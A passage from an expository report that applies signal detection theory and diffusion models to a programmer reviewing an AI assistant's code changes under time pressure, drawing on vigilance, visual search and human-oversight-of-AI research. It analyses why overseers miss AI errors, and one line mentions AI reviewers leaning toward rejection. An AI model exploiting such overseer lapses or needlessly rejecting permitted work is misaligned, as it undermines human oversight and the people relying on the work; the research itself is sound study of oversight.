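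| 1 | 0.8 (same offset) | 62% | 8% | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.65 (offset halved too) | 42% | 16% | 1.2 | 0.40 |

If the offset stays at 0.3, the deadline doubles c and the reviewer approves 62% of flawed items. If the offset shrinks in proportion to the boundaries, c hardly changes and the reviewer approves 42%. In both cases d′ falls by about half.

The same offset in the starting point makes the ratio of the distances to the two boundaries more unequal when the boundaries are closer together. If the boundaries are 2 apart and the starting point is 0.3 from the midpoint towards "approve", the distances are 0.7 to "approve" and 1.3 to "reject", so "reject" is a little under twice as far. If the boundaries are 1 apart and the offset is the same, the distances are 0.2 and 0.8, so "reject" is four times as far.

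When the drift rates are +1 and −1, the formula implies that the odds of approving a sound item are e^(2a) times the odds of approving a flawed one. The starting point cancels out, so the ratio is about 55 with boundaries 2 apart and 7.4 with boundaries 1 apart. The small changes in d′ when only the starting point changes appear only because d′ is based on bell curves, which don't match the diffusion model exactly.

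Which scaling applies depends on whether the offset represents a belief about the items or something more like a habit, and either is possible. With these drift rates, starting 0.3 closer to "approve" is equivalent to having already seen evidence that makes the item 1.8 times as likely to be sound as flawed. If the reviewer starts there because they believe that just under two-thirds of items are sound, a deadline is no reason to change that belief, and the offset should stay at 0.3. If the reviewer habitually starts about two-thirds of the way to "approve", the offset should shrink with the boundaries.

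A third possibility is that the reviewer starts midway between the boundaries but reads the evidence too favourably. This is a shift in what Ratcliff and McKoon call the drift criterion. Suppose sound items drift toward "approve" at 1.4 and flawed items toward "reject" at only 0.6. With boundaries 2 apart, the reviewer misses 23% of flawed items and falsely rejects 6% of sound ones, the same rates as the reviewer who starts at 1.3. But for this reviewer, halving the boundary separation lowers c from 0.42 to 0.24, and misses rise only to 35%.

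So a deadline can double c, leave it unchanged or nearly halve it, even if the reviewer's unhurried hit and false-alarm rates are the same in all three cases, which means those rates can't predict which will happen.

Response times help distinguish a shifted starting point from tilted evidence. In the model, with boundaries 2 apart and a start at 1.3, wrong approvals of flawed items average 0.57 seconds and correct rejections average 0.92 seconds. With a midway start and tilted evidence, both average 0.90 seconds. Quick wrong approvals therefore suggest a shifted starting point, though they could also be fast guesses.

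### When false alarms are close to zero

These distinctions depend on measuring false alarms well, which is difficult if the reviewer hardly ever rejects a sound item.

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 3 becomes more lenient, and c rises from 0.5 to 1. Hits fall from 84% to 69%, and false alarms fall from 2.3% to 0.6%. In a test with 25 sound items, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times, and the usual correction replaces each zero with a rate of 2%. The measured d′ then falls from about 3.1 to 2.6, and the measured c rises by only half as much as it should. The reviewer's ability hasn't changed, but the record looks like a loss of sensitivity because the measured false-alarm rate stayed at 2% while the hit rate fell.

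This problem is central to a long dispute over vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. People usually detect fewer of these events as a session goes on. In these studies, the rare event corresponds to a flawed item and failing to report it corresponds to approving the item, so a shift that vigilance researchers call "conservative" is a rise in c.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory to the decline. Broadbent and Gregory found a change in criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Later work seemed to reconcile these results, because it found losses of sensitivity mainly when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that measured sensitivity declined in most of 138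 experimental conditions, across a wider range of tasks.

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many such declines could be shifts of criterion mistaken for losses of sensitivity. They asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some were lures, which named animals without four legs and so were easier to report by mistake. Sensitivity fell over time in both groups when it was calculated from all the words. It didn't fall when it was calculated from only the four-legged animals and the lures, though the criterion still shifted.

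The lures are a clever solution because they produce enough false alarms to measure. But the experiment used one unusual task. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) also argue, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, that Thomson and colleagues misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their own study. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature. They reject the idea that sensitivity never declines, but accept that very low false-alarm rates can make it appear to decline when it hasn't. In one large dataset they cite, the apparent loss occurred only in people who started with almost no false alarms.

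Replacing d′ with another statistic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral in either direction, even if true sensitivity stays the same. A′ is a popular alternative to d′ and is often described as making no assumptions about the shape of the curves. Adding half a count to every cell of the hit and false-alarm table before calculating sensitivity worked better. The simulations also supported using a statistical model that estimates everyone's results together, which moderates the extreme ones.

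Someone who approves nearly everything necessarily has few false alarms, so a deadline that makes them more lenient could easily look as if it had made them worse at spotting flaws.

### Lapses of attention

Suppose an inattentive reviewer has the same ability and cut-off as the careful programmer but looks properly at only 60% of changes and approves the rest unseen. They miss 50% of flawed changes, like the lenient and weaker reviewers, and falsely reject 10% of sound ones. The formulas give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 0.65, so the reviewer appears both weaker and more lenient than the careful programmer. On the changes they actually read, they are neither.

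Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain why the usual formulas can't detect this. The formulas assume that every answer comes from comparing evidence with a cut-off, which isn't true of a guess. Two numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, are also too few to estimate the at least four quantities that a full account needs: sensitivity, criterion, how often attention lapses and how often the person guesses each answer during a lapse.

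Researchers can get the missing information by varying how obvious the flaws are. Below, a flaw that is "twice as plain" has a curve twice as far from the curve for sound items, and every reviewer keeps the same cut-off.

| Reviewer | Ordinary flaws missed | Twice as plain | Three times as plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | almost none |
| Weaker | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Inattentive | 50% | 40% | 40% |

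The lenient reviewer catches nearly every flaw once the signs are strong enough. The weaker reviewer improves more gradually as the signs get stronger. The inattentive reviewer still misses 40% of even obvious flaws, because they never looked at those changes.

Plotting the share of items rejected against the strength of the flaw gives a psychometric curve, which is usually S-shaped. Changing the criterion slides the curve sideways, and losing sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses and guesses change the levels at which it flattens out.

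McCarley and Yamani used these curves to compare the start and end of a visual vigilance task in 99 young adults. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) reports a more conservative criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses at the end. Comparing curves is a better test than comparing d′ values because each explanation predicts a different change in the curve.

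The loss of sensitivity has held up less well than the other two findings. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a shift in criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (2022), Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez fitted psychometric curves to existing data from 553 people. They found that lapses explained what an earlier analysis of the same data had identified as a loss of sensitivity.

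*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint with 356 participants, used noisy images and 40 trials a minute to make a loss of sensitivity more likely, but reports decisive evidence against such a loss. It also attributes an apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model, so even psychometric curves can be misleading if the model behind them is wrong.

Lapses and shifts of criterion probably explain most of the decline over a long session. This is consistent with the prediction that deadlines lower d′, because a deadline reduces the evidence a person can gather about each item, whereas these experiments compared early and late trials in a session.

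Stable hit and false-alarm rates can hide changes too. In the experiment by Gyles and colleagues, participants saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged whether they came from the higher or lower of two overlapping ranges. By the last four minutes, participants lapsed more often and were less likely to guess "signal" during a lapse, but their estimates of the numbers had become more precise. These changes partly cancelled out, so their answers changed only modestly.

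### Curves of different widths

Some flaws are obvious and others are nearly invisible, so the signs of a flaw may well vary more in strength among flawed items than among sound ones. If so, moving the cut-off alone can change the measured d′.

Suppose the two curves have centres 2 apart, and the flawed curve is one and a half times as wide as the sound one. As a reviewer becomes more lenient, the results are:

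| Cut-off, from the centre of the sound curve | Hits | False alarms | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 75% | 16% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, but the measured d′ rises by half. A deadline that made this reviewer more lenient and slightly less able could therefore leave the measured d′ unchanged. If the sound items were the more varied ones, becoming more lenient would instead look like a loss of sensitivity.

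Broadbent questioned the assumption of equal widths as early as 1971, according to a review of vigilance research by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. He also doubted that people can always arrange evidence along a single scale. Code review gives some reason to share that doubt, since a programmer may be good at spotting arithmetic errors but poor at spotting security holes. A single d′ for both would be an average, and it would change if the mixture of flaws changed.

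When the distributions of evidence for the two kinds of case have unequal widths, confidence ratings help tell a shift of criterion from a loss of sensitivity. They trace the reviewer's ROC curve, which does not change if only the criterion has moved.

### Applying the distinction to oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that researchers should analyse human oversight of AI in terms of sensitivity and response bias, the readiness to report an error when there are signs of one. Laws and ethical guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces the risks of AI systems in high-risk settings, which requires people to detect the systems' errors. Because detection depends on both sensitivity and response bias, Langer and colleagues conclude that researchers should study which features of the task, the system and the person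 affect each. They count an error that the overseer reports as a hit, as this report does.

They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, which complicates the analysis because people first have to agree on what is unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) retells their example of a system that selects job candidates for interview. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer can calculate this ratio exactly, but whether to call the result unfair is often left to the overseer's or their supervisor's discretion.

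If the standard requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, this result is a flawed item, and approving it is a miss. If the standard is 70%, the result is sound, and rejecting it is a false alarm. Until someone chooses a standard, no one can count the overseer's hits and false alarms, so d′ and c are undefined. Two overseers who disagree about this case may see the evidence equally well but apply different standards. With groups this small, one more invitation to a woman would remove the gap, so even under a clear standard the result may be weak evidence about whether the system is unfair in general.

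Langer and colleagues propose a way to study oversight, but they don't show that d′ and c predict how overseers behave. Researchers have started to use this approach in experiments. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies signal detection theory to people checking information that an AI system has extracted. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) come closer to the diffusion model in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They describe overseers as accumulating evidence until there is enough to justify intervening, but don't fit drift rates or boundaries to data.

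### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

A manager who sees reviewers missing half of all flaws might tell them to reject whenever in doubt. Suppose each reviewer responds by moving their cut-off one standard deviation toward rejection.

| Reviewer | Misses, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% → 16% | 2% → 16% |
| Weaker | 50% → 16% | 16% → 50% |
| Inattentive | 50% → 41% | 10% → 30% |

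After the instruction, the lenient reviewer performs like the careful one. The weaker reviewer also catches more flaws, but now rejects half of all sound changes. The inattentive reviewer's false alarms triple, but they still miss most of the flaws they missed before, because the instruction affects only the changes they read.

The weaker reviewer needs better evidence, such as tests to run or more time to read. Gaube and colleagues argue that successful monitoring requires having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Clearer interfaces and alerts mainly help people notice signs of a problem, while feedback on past outcomes and clear standards for what counts as a problem help them interpret those signs. Only some of these changes would raise d′, since a clearer standard, for example, might mostly move the cut-off.

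Lapses need a different remedy. In the early vigilance experiments that Klein and Feltmate review, Mackworth found that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in detections, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

When a deadline has affected both d′ and c, it matters which the manager corrects first. The hurried reviewer, with boundaries 1 apart and a starting point of 0.8, misses 62% of flawed items and rejects 8% of sound ones (false alarms). Moving the starting point back to the middle without relaxing the deadline cuts misses to 27% but raises false alarms to 27%. Relaxing the deadline, so that the boundaries return to 2 apart, cuts misses to 23% and false alarms to 6%. It also halves c, even though the starting point is still 0.3 from the middle. The extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to gather more evidence.

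## Why would a hurried reviewer lean toward approving?

If a deadline only moves the decision boundaries closer together, it makes a reviewer less accurate but no more lenient. If hurried reviewers do lean toward approval, haste either strengthens an existing leaning or changes how they review. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists speed–accuracy tradeoffs among the influences on people's criteria, alongside instructions and incentives, but doesn't give the direction of the effect.

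A hurried reviewer could lean toward approving for at least four reasons. Flaws may be so rare that approving is more likely to be correct, or the reviewer may be confident enough to approve before looking. A search that stops early finds fewer flaws, and rejecting may take more effort than approving. Several of these reasons could apply at once.

### Flaws are rare

The programmer knows before reading any code that most of the assistant's changes work. A hurried review more often leaves the programmer unsure whether a particular change works, and in that case approving is usually the better choice.

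To see how far this should shift the criterion, suppose the programmer has read a change and thinks it has probability q of being flawed. The expected loss from approving it is q times the loss from a miss, and the expected loss from rejecting it is (1 − q) times the loss from a false alarm. The programmer should reject the change when approving it has the larger expected loss.

The value of q depends on prevalence and on what the programmer saw. Let p be the prevalence of flaws. The odds that the change is flawed are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often flawed changes show signs like these than sound changes do. The programmer should therefore reject when

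likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x to the right of the midpoint is e^(d′x). It equals β at the best criterion, so

best c = ln β / d′

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same formula and notes that the best criterion becomes extreme when d′ is very small. This is because weak evidence rarely outweighs a strong expectation. The costs in the formula are differences between outcomes. The cost of a miss, for example, is how much worse it is to approve a flawed change than to reject it.

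If 3% of changes are flawed, the formula gives these results for an unhurried reviewer with d′ = 2 and a hurried one with d′ = 1:

| Cost of a miss | d′ | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 2 | 1.74 | 23% | 0.3% |
| Same as a false alarm | 1 | 3.48 | 0.15% | almost none |
| 30 times a false alarm | 2 | 0.04 | 83% | 15% |
| 30 times a false alarm | 1 | 0.07 | 66% | 28% |

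If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a change count as equally bad, the hurried reviewer should catch about one flaw in 700. The formula minimises the total number of errors, and looking for flaws barely reduces that total. Out of 1,000 changes, someone who approves everything gets 970 right, while the unhurried reviewer, using the best possible criterion, gets 974 right.

As Maniscalco and colleagues stress, a criterion can be optimal only for a particular goal. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, that difference almost exactly offsets the rarity of flaws, and haste hardly moves the criterion. The hurried reviewer then rejects 29% of changes, against 17% for the unhurried one, because lower sensitivity produces more false alarms. So the rarity of flaws justifies a strong lean toward approval only if misses aren't much worse than false alarms.

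Reviewers may also misjudge the cost of a miss because that cost varies so much. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) argue in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that signal detection research has neglected this variation. Suppose missing a flaw costs no more than a false alarm in 99 cases out of 100, but 3,000 times as much in the hundredth, and the reviewer can't tell the flaws apart. The average miss then costs about 31 times as much as a false alarm, and a reviewer with d′ = 2 should catch 84% of flaws. A reviewer who sets the criterion with a typical flaw in mind will catch only 23%.

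### Do people become more lenient when flaws are rare?

The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. A display with a target is like a flawed item under review, and answering "absent" is like approving.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people become much less accurate when targets are rare. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) described a later experiment in which the criterion changed with prevalence but d′ did not.

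Whether people who miss 30% of rare targets are doing badly depends on their false alarm rate. If they also had 7% false alarms at 50% prevalence, an equally able person trying to minimize errors would miss 53% of targets at 1% prevalence. If they had only 1% false alarms, that person would miss 24%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 1–30% of trials to one with targets on 40–60%. The criterion was higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations of participants' scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity did not reliably differ. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful than its size. The average may be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible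 comparisons had enough data to include.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a research session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening. This evidence is unusually realistic, though the research session may have differed from clinical work in more than how common cancer was.

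People may even adjust to how common each type of target is. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a programmer who often finds arithmetic errors might still miss a type of security hole they have rarely seen.

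These results show that rarity makes people lenient, but they don't show that haste strengthens the effect. The formula predicts that it should, because haste lowers d′, which raises the best c. Caruso and colleagues also expected a larger shift under tight time limits, because people would get used to answering on less evidence. But they found no reliable difference in the shift among tasks with limits under 6 seconds, limits of 8 to 12 seconds, and no limit.

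This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because the comparison is between different studies. Caruso and colleagues suggest that tasks with strict deadlines are often easier in other ways, such as having fewer items to search. Easier displays might have kept d′ high despite the deadline.

There are two other reasons to doubt that people follow the formula closely. First, Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the effect of prevalence, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Reviewers may therefore stay too lenient even when they know that misses have serious consequences.

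Second, people have to learn that flaws are rare. In the meta-analysis, telling people after every trial whether they were right enlarged the shift by nearly one standard deviation compared with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for work where immediate feedback is uncommon. Code review often lacks such feedback, since a flaw may surface months after approval or never. The effect could still be large if programmers take the absence of complaints as proof that their approvals were right.

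### The reviewer is already sure enough

Rarity can have a more drastic effect when the model includes time. Wald's procedure stops as soon as the odds in favour of one answer are high enough, and what the person knew beforehand counts toward those odds.

If 97% of changes are sound, the odds that the next one is sound are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, before the programmer has looked at it. A programmer who wants to be 95% sure needs odds of only 19 to 1, so under the procedure they would approve without looking.

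In the diffusion model, the starting point lies beyond the "approve" boundary. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, on which the prior odds come to 3.5 and 95% confidence requires 2.9. With the noise σ and the drift rate both set to 1, the boundaries for 95% confidence are 2.9 apart, so each is 1.5 from the midpoint. The prior odds put the starting point 1.7 from the midpoint, on the "approve" side.

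A reviewer who demands more confidence does have to look, but a small relaxation of the demand has a large effect. With 3% of items flawed and time in seconds, the model gives:

| Confidence required | Flawed items approved | Average time, sound item | Average time, flawed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3% | 1.7 s | 5.0 s |
| 99% | 33% | 0.6 s | 2.5 s |
| 98% | 66% | 0.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 97% or less | 100% | none | none |

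By definition, a reviewer who approves at 98% confidence is wrong in 2% of approvals. Only 3% of all items are flawed, so the reviewer must be approving about two-thirds of the flawed ones, but almost never rejects a sound one.

A deadline that lowers the required confidence from 99.9% to 98% therefore saves a second and a half on each sound item and lets through about 20 times as many flaws. The starting point here reflects a belief about the items, so it doesn't move as the boundaries close in. The reviewer might not feel careless, since they are still right about 98% of the time.

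Approving without looking can also make economic sense. Suppose a check takes $5 worth of the programmer's time, a missed flaw costs $100, and 3% of changes are flawed. Approving a change unseen then has an expected loss of $3, so even a perfect check would cost more than it saves. If a missed flaw costs $1,000, the expected loss is $30 and the check is probably worthwhile. A deadline makes the programmer's time more valuable, so the expected loss must be larger to justify a check.

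There is some evidence that people decide on expectation alone. *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) describes a difficult search task in which people reported targets faster when prevalence was high. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with no targets, where the reports can't have come from seeing one.

People also seem to check less when the source has a good record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people each completed 120 missions, with up to a minute per mission to accept or reject a computer's choice of uninhabited vehicle. The computer was correct on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for others. Those with the more reliable computer decided faster and did better overall, but high reliability was also associated with accepting wrong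 advice. Showing more of the computer's calculations did not remove that problem.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that reduced checking may be responsible, and they regard it as a reasonable adaptation to a good record. But with a record of 90%, someone who wanted to be 95% sure would still have needed to look. The experiment is more consistent with a general reduction in checking than with approval without looking.

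Visual search provides a direct reason to doubt the extreme version. When Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, about 99.7% of their "absent" answers were right. Anyone satisfied with 99% confidence could have answered "absent" every time. The participants found most of the targets, so they wanted more certainty than prevalence alone could provide. But they had agreed to take part in a search experiment, and a programmer with 40 requests waiting may be less patient.

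Requiring the same confidence for both answers also makes sense only if the two errors are about equally harmful. When a miss is 30 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should require much more confidence to approve than to reject, and most of the reason to approve something without looking at it disappears.

Someone who never checks also can't discover that the prevalence of flaws has changed. If an update to the assistant raised the share of flawed changes from 3% to 30%, a programmer who approved everything unseen would learn of it only from customers. Occasional checks can catch flaws, and they also let the programmer test whether flaws are still rare enough to justify approving the other changes unseen.

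### The search stops early

The reviewer described so far leans toward approval because of what they expect. A reviewer with no particular expectations can also lean that way if they look for flaws one place at a time.

Suppose a flawed change has one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. The programmer spots it 90% of the time when they inspect the right place. Each inspected place also has a 0.5% chance of looking wrong when it is fine. The programmer rejects the change on finding something wrong and approves it otherwise. (The figures leave out the rare case of rejecting a flawed change for the wrong reason.)

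| Places inspected | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 9.5% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 14 | 63% | 6.8% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 36% | 3.9% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 18% | 2.0% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A programmer who has time to check only 8 places judges each one exactly as before, but their c is 1.1, as if they had become far more willing to approve. The lean comes from the task, because finding one problem is enough to reject a change, but approving it properly requires checking every place. A programmer who runs out of time without finding a problem approves the change.

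The false-alarm rate falls along with the hit rate, because the programmer inspects fewer places where something sound might look wrong. If the false-alarm rate had stayed constant, we could tell that the cut-off hadn't moved. Instead, the two rates look like those of someone who is both less able and more lenient.

As with lapses of attention, the difference would show in how often the reviewer misses obvious flaws. Someone who stops after 8 places misses 60% of even the most obvious flaws, because they never reach them. If they always read from the top, the misses will cluster toward the end of the change.

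Wolfe and Van Wert found evidence that people stop sooner when targets are rare. People answered "absent" faster as prevalence fell, but the time they took to report a target didn't change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion for judging each item and a "quitting threshold" that determines when to stop searching.

The quitting threshold may also depend on how quickly people usually find the target. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, software tracked eye movements so it could add a target to the display unnoticed after a set delay. When targets appeared after 2 seconds rather than 4, people inspected fewer items before answering "absent". In one experiment they gave up more than 3 seconds sooner, or about 25% faster, than people in a control experiment without the manipulation.

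The same could happen in code review. Suppose most of the flaws a reviewer catches are obvious and take 20 seconds to find. The reviewer may learn to stop after about a minute, which is too soon to find subtle flaws. Each easy success would then shorten the next search, even without a deadline.

Professionals often search incompletely. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies indicate that in more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed, they never looked directly at the area around the cancer. They did look there in the remaining cases, up to two-thirds of the total, so incomplete search can't explain every miss.

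Some findings suggest that quitting early does not cause most misses of rare targets. If it did, slowing people down should help, provided they spent the extra time searching. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven experimental manipulations, one of which forced people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays did reduce the shift in criterion.

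*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against early quitting as the cause of the effect in dynamic search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials. They go further in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributing the misses mainly to attention drifting from the task, similar to the lapses found in vigilance studies.

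These objections concern why people miss rare targets when they could have kept searching. Under a tight deadline, they may be unable to continue. If a programmer needs ten minutes to read 20 places but has only four minutes, some places will go unread whatever their usual quitting threshold. Early stopping is therefore the most straightforward of the four explanations when a long review has a strict time limit. It probably matters least for a one-line command, which the programmer can read at a glance.

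### Rejecting takes more effort

Approving a change usually takes one keypress, while rejecting it may mean explaining what is wrong, waiting for a new version and reading that too. The reviewer has this extra work whether or not the change was flawed.

The formula for the best criterion can include the effort. Let M be the cost of a miss to the reviewer, A the cost of a false alarm and E the effort of rejecting. Effort makes a false alarm more expensive, raising its cost from A to A + E. It also cancels part of the benefit of catching a flaw, which falls from M to M − E. The cut-off becomes

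β = [(1 − p)/p] × (A + E)/(M − E)

To separate effort from rarity, suppose half the changes are flawed and that M and A are both 10.

| Effort of rejecting | Misses, unhurried (d′ = 2) | Misses, hurried (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 33% | 73% |
| 8 | 54% | 96% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 100% |

Without effort, haste doubles the misses but doesn't make the reviewer lean either way, because false alarms also rise from 16% to 31%. With an effort of 5, haste raises misses from 33% to 73%, while false alarms stay at about 6%. Once the effort reaches 10, catching a flaw is worth nothing to the reviewer, who should approve everything. The formula then has no solution, which matches Maniscalco and colleagues' condition that being right must be worth more than being wrong for both kinds of item.

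Haste could raise the effort term E as well as lower d′. A five-minute explanation is a minor nuisance on a free afternoon but a serious problem ten minutes before a release. If the consequences of a miss or a false alarm fall mostly on other people or on later days, the deadline leaves them unchanged while E rises from, say, 5 to 8. The lower d′ and higher E would then both move a hurried reviewer from the top right of the table toward the bottom right.

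The reviewer's decision depends on the consequences for the reviewer rather than for the shop. If a programmer misses a rounding error during review, customers may lose thousands of dollars while the programmer faces only an awkward conversation. The same formula can therefore favor approval for the programmer and rejection for the shop's owner, even if both agree about how likely the flaw is.

A default can favour approval even when both answers take the same effort. The software might highlight "approve" in advance, so that pressing Enter accepts the change. The programmer may also have pressed the approve key so often that the movement has become automatic. Caruso and colleagues list such "prepotent" motor responses among the factors that influence the effect of rare targets. Some experiments suggest that people under mental load accept statements as true more readily, which would similarly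 favour approval.

The diffusion model most naturally represents a default as a starting point nearer to "approve". Bontje and colleagues note that placing the two boundaries at unequal distances can favour one response in the same way. As in the earlier example, a deadline strengthens the leaning if the head start stays the same, but hardly changes it if the head start shrinks along with the distance between the boundaries.

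Some software goes further and approves any request that nobody answers in time. Every unfinished review then becomes an approval, even if the evidence favored rejection. Because the reviewer can act only by rejecting, a model of the decision has a single boundary. Bontje and colleagues point out that in such models a shifted starting point can't be distinguished from a change in the boundary. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from response times whether the default had made the reviewer lean toward approval from the start or demand more evidence before rejecting.

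The main weakness of this explanation is that the formulas predict what effort and defaults of a given size would do, but don't give their actual size. Visual search experiments don't provide it either, because pressing "absent" normally takes no less effort than pressing "present". A good test would keep the items and deadlines the same and change only which answer needs an explanation or which button the software highlights. The leaning should shrink or reverse if effort or defaults cause it, but persist if rarity does.

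### When haste should favour rejection

Each of these explanations would instead explain a lean toward rejecting if the circumstances were reversed. For example, when β is below 1, ln β is negative, so the best c is negative and becomes more negative as d′ falls. A hurried reviewer should then reject more readily.

| Situation | False alarms, unhurried (d′ = 2) | False alarms, hurried (d′ = 1) | Misses, unhurried → hurried |
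|---|---|---|---|
| 70% flawed, equal costs | 28% | 64% | 8% → 9% |
| 3% flawed, a miss costs 100 times a false alarm | 33% | 74% | 6% → 5% |
| 50% flawed, approving takes an effort of 5 | 33% | 73% | 6% → 5% |

In all three situations, haste more than doubles the false alarms but barely changes the misses. The reviewer keeps misses from rising much by rejecting most of the sound items.

If 3% of items are flawed and approving takes as much effort as rejecting, a reviewer without time to read an item properly should approve it unless a miss would do more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss on a change to a button's colour may well do less harm than that. A miss on a command that deletes a customer database would surely do more, so the reviewer should reject it. The same programmer could therefore be right to approve one request and reject the next, even with the same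 amount of time for each.

People may not reverse their leaning this neatly, because they adapt poorly to payoffs. But they do seem to respond to information about their errors. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare.

When people sort items such as coloured dots one at a time without feedback, making one category rarer can lead them to apply it more broadly, the opposite of rarity's usual effect. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A programmer who rarely sees a real flaw might start rejecting changes for untidy formatting. Caruso and colleagues note that withholding feedback in visual search has usually weakened the bias toward answering "absent" without reversing it, so concept change may apply more to judgments with blurry categories,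 such as whether code is good enough, than to finding a definite bug.

Rejecting is sometimes the easier choice. Approving may require a signature, a written justification or personal responsibility for the outcome, while a rejection needs no explanation. Software can also treat an unanswered request as refused. Reviewers' tendencies differ too, and some AI reviewers lean toward rejection.

An unfinished search can also end in rejection, if the reviewer is looking for proof that an item is sound. Suppose the programmer approves a change only after finding a test that shows it works, and that for a sound change this test is in one of 20 places. With the same chances of success and error as before, a programmer who stops after 8 places approves only 36% of sound changes and 4% of flawed ones. Their c is about −1.1, equal in size and opposite in sign to the c of the programmer who was looking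 for flaws.

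## What do timed experiments on human judgment find?

Experiments with time limits mostly agree that haste lowers sensitivity. They disagree about whether it also shifts the criterion.

Participants judged, for example, whether two faces matched, whether a headline was true or whether a blood cell was healthy. Answering "match", "true" or "healthy" counts as approving, so mismatched faces, false headlines and cancer cells are the flawed items. In the figures below, a positive criterion (c) always means a leaning toward approval. Some papers use the opposite convention, and their signs have been reversed.

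### Matching faces against the clock

In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) built a laboratory version of a passport officer's task of spotting rare impostors while a queue builds up. In their first experiment, 80 students judged 200 pairs of photographs, each made up of a student ID picture and a high-quality portrait taken at least three months later. Only 15 pairs (7.5%) showed two different people. The students knew that mismatches would be less common than matches, but not how rare they were.

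A row of icons showed how many pairs remained, and a gauge showed whether the student was on track to meet the target average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. Students could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later. Everyone worked at all five speeds, some starting with the slowest and others with the fastest.

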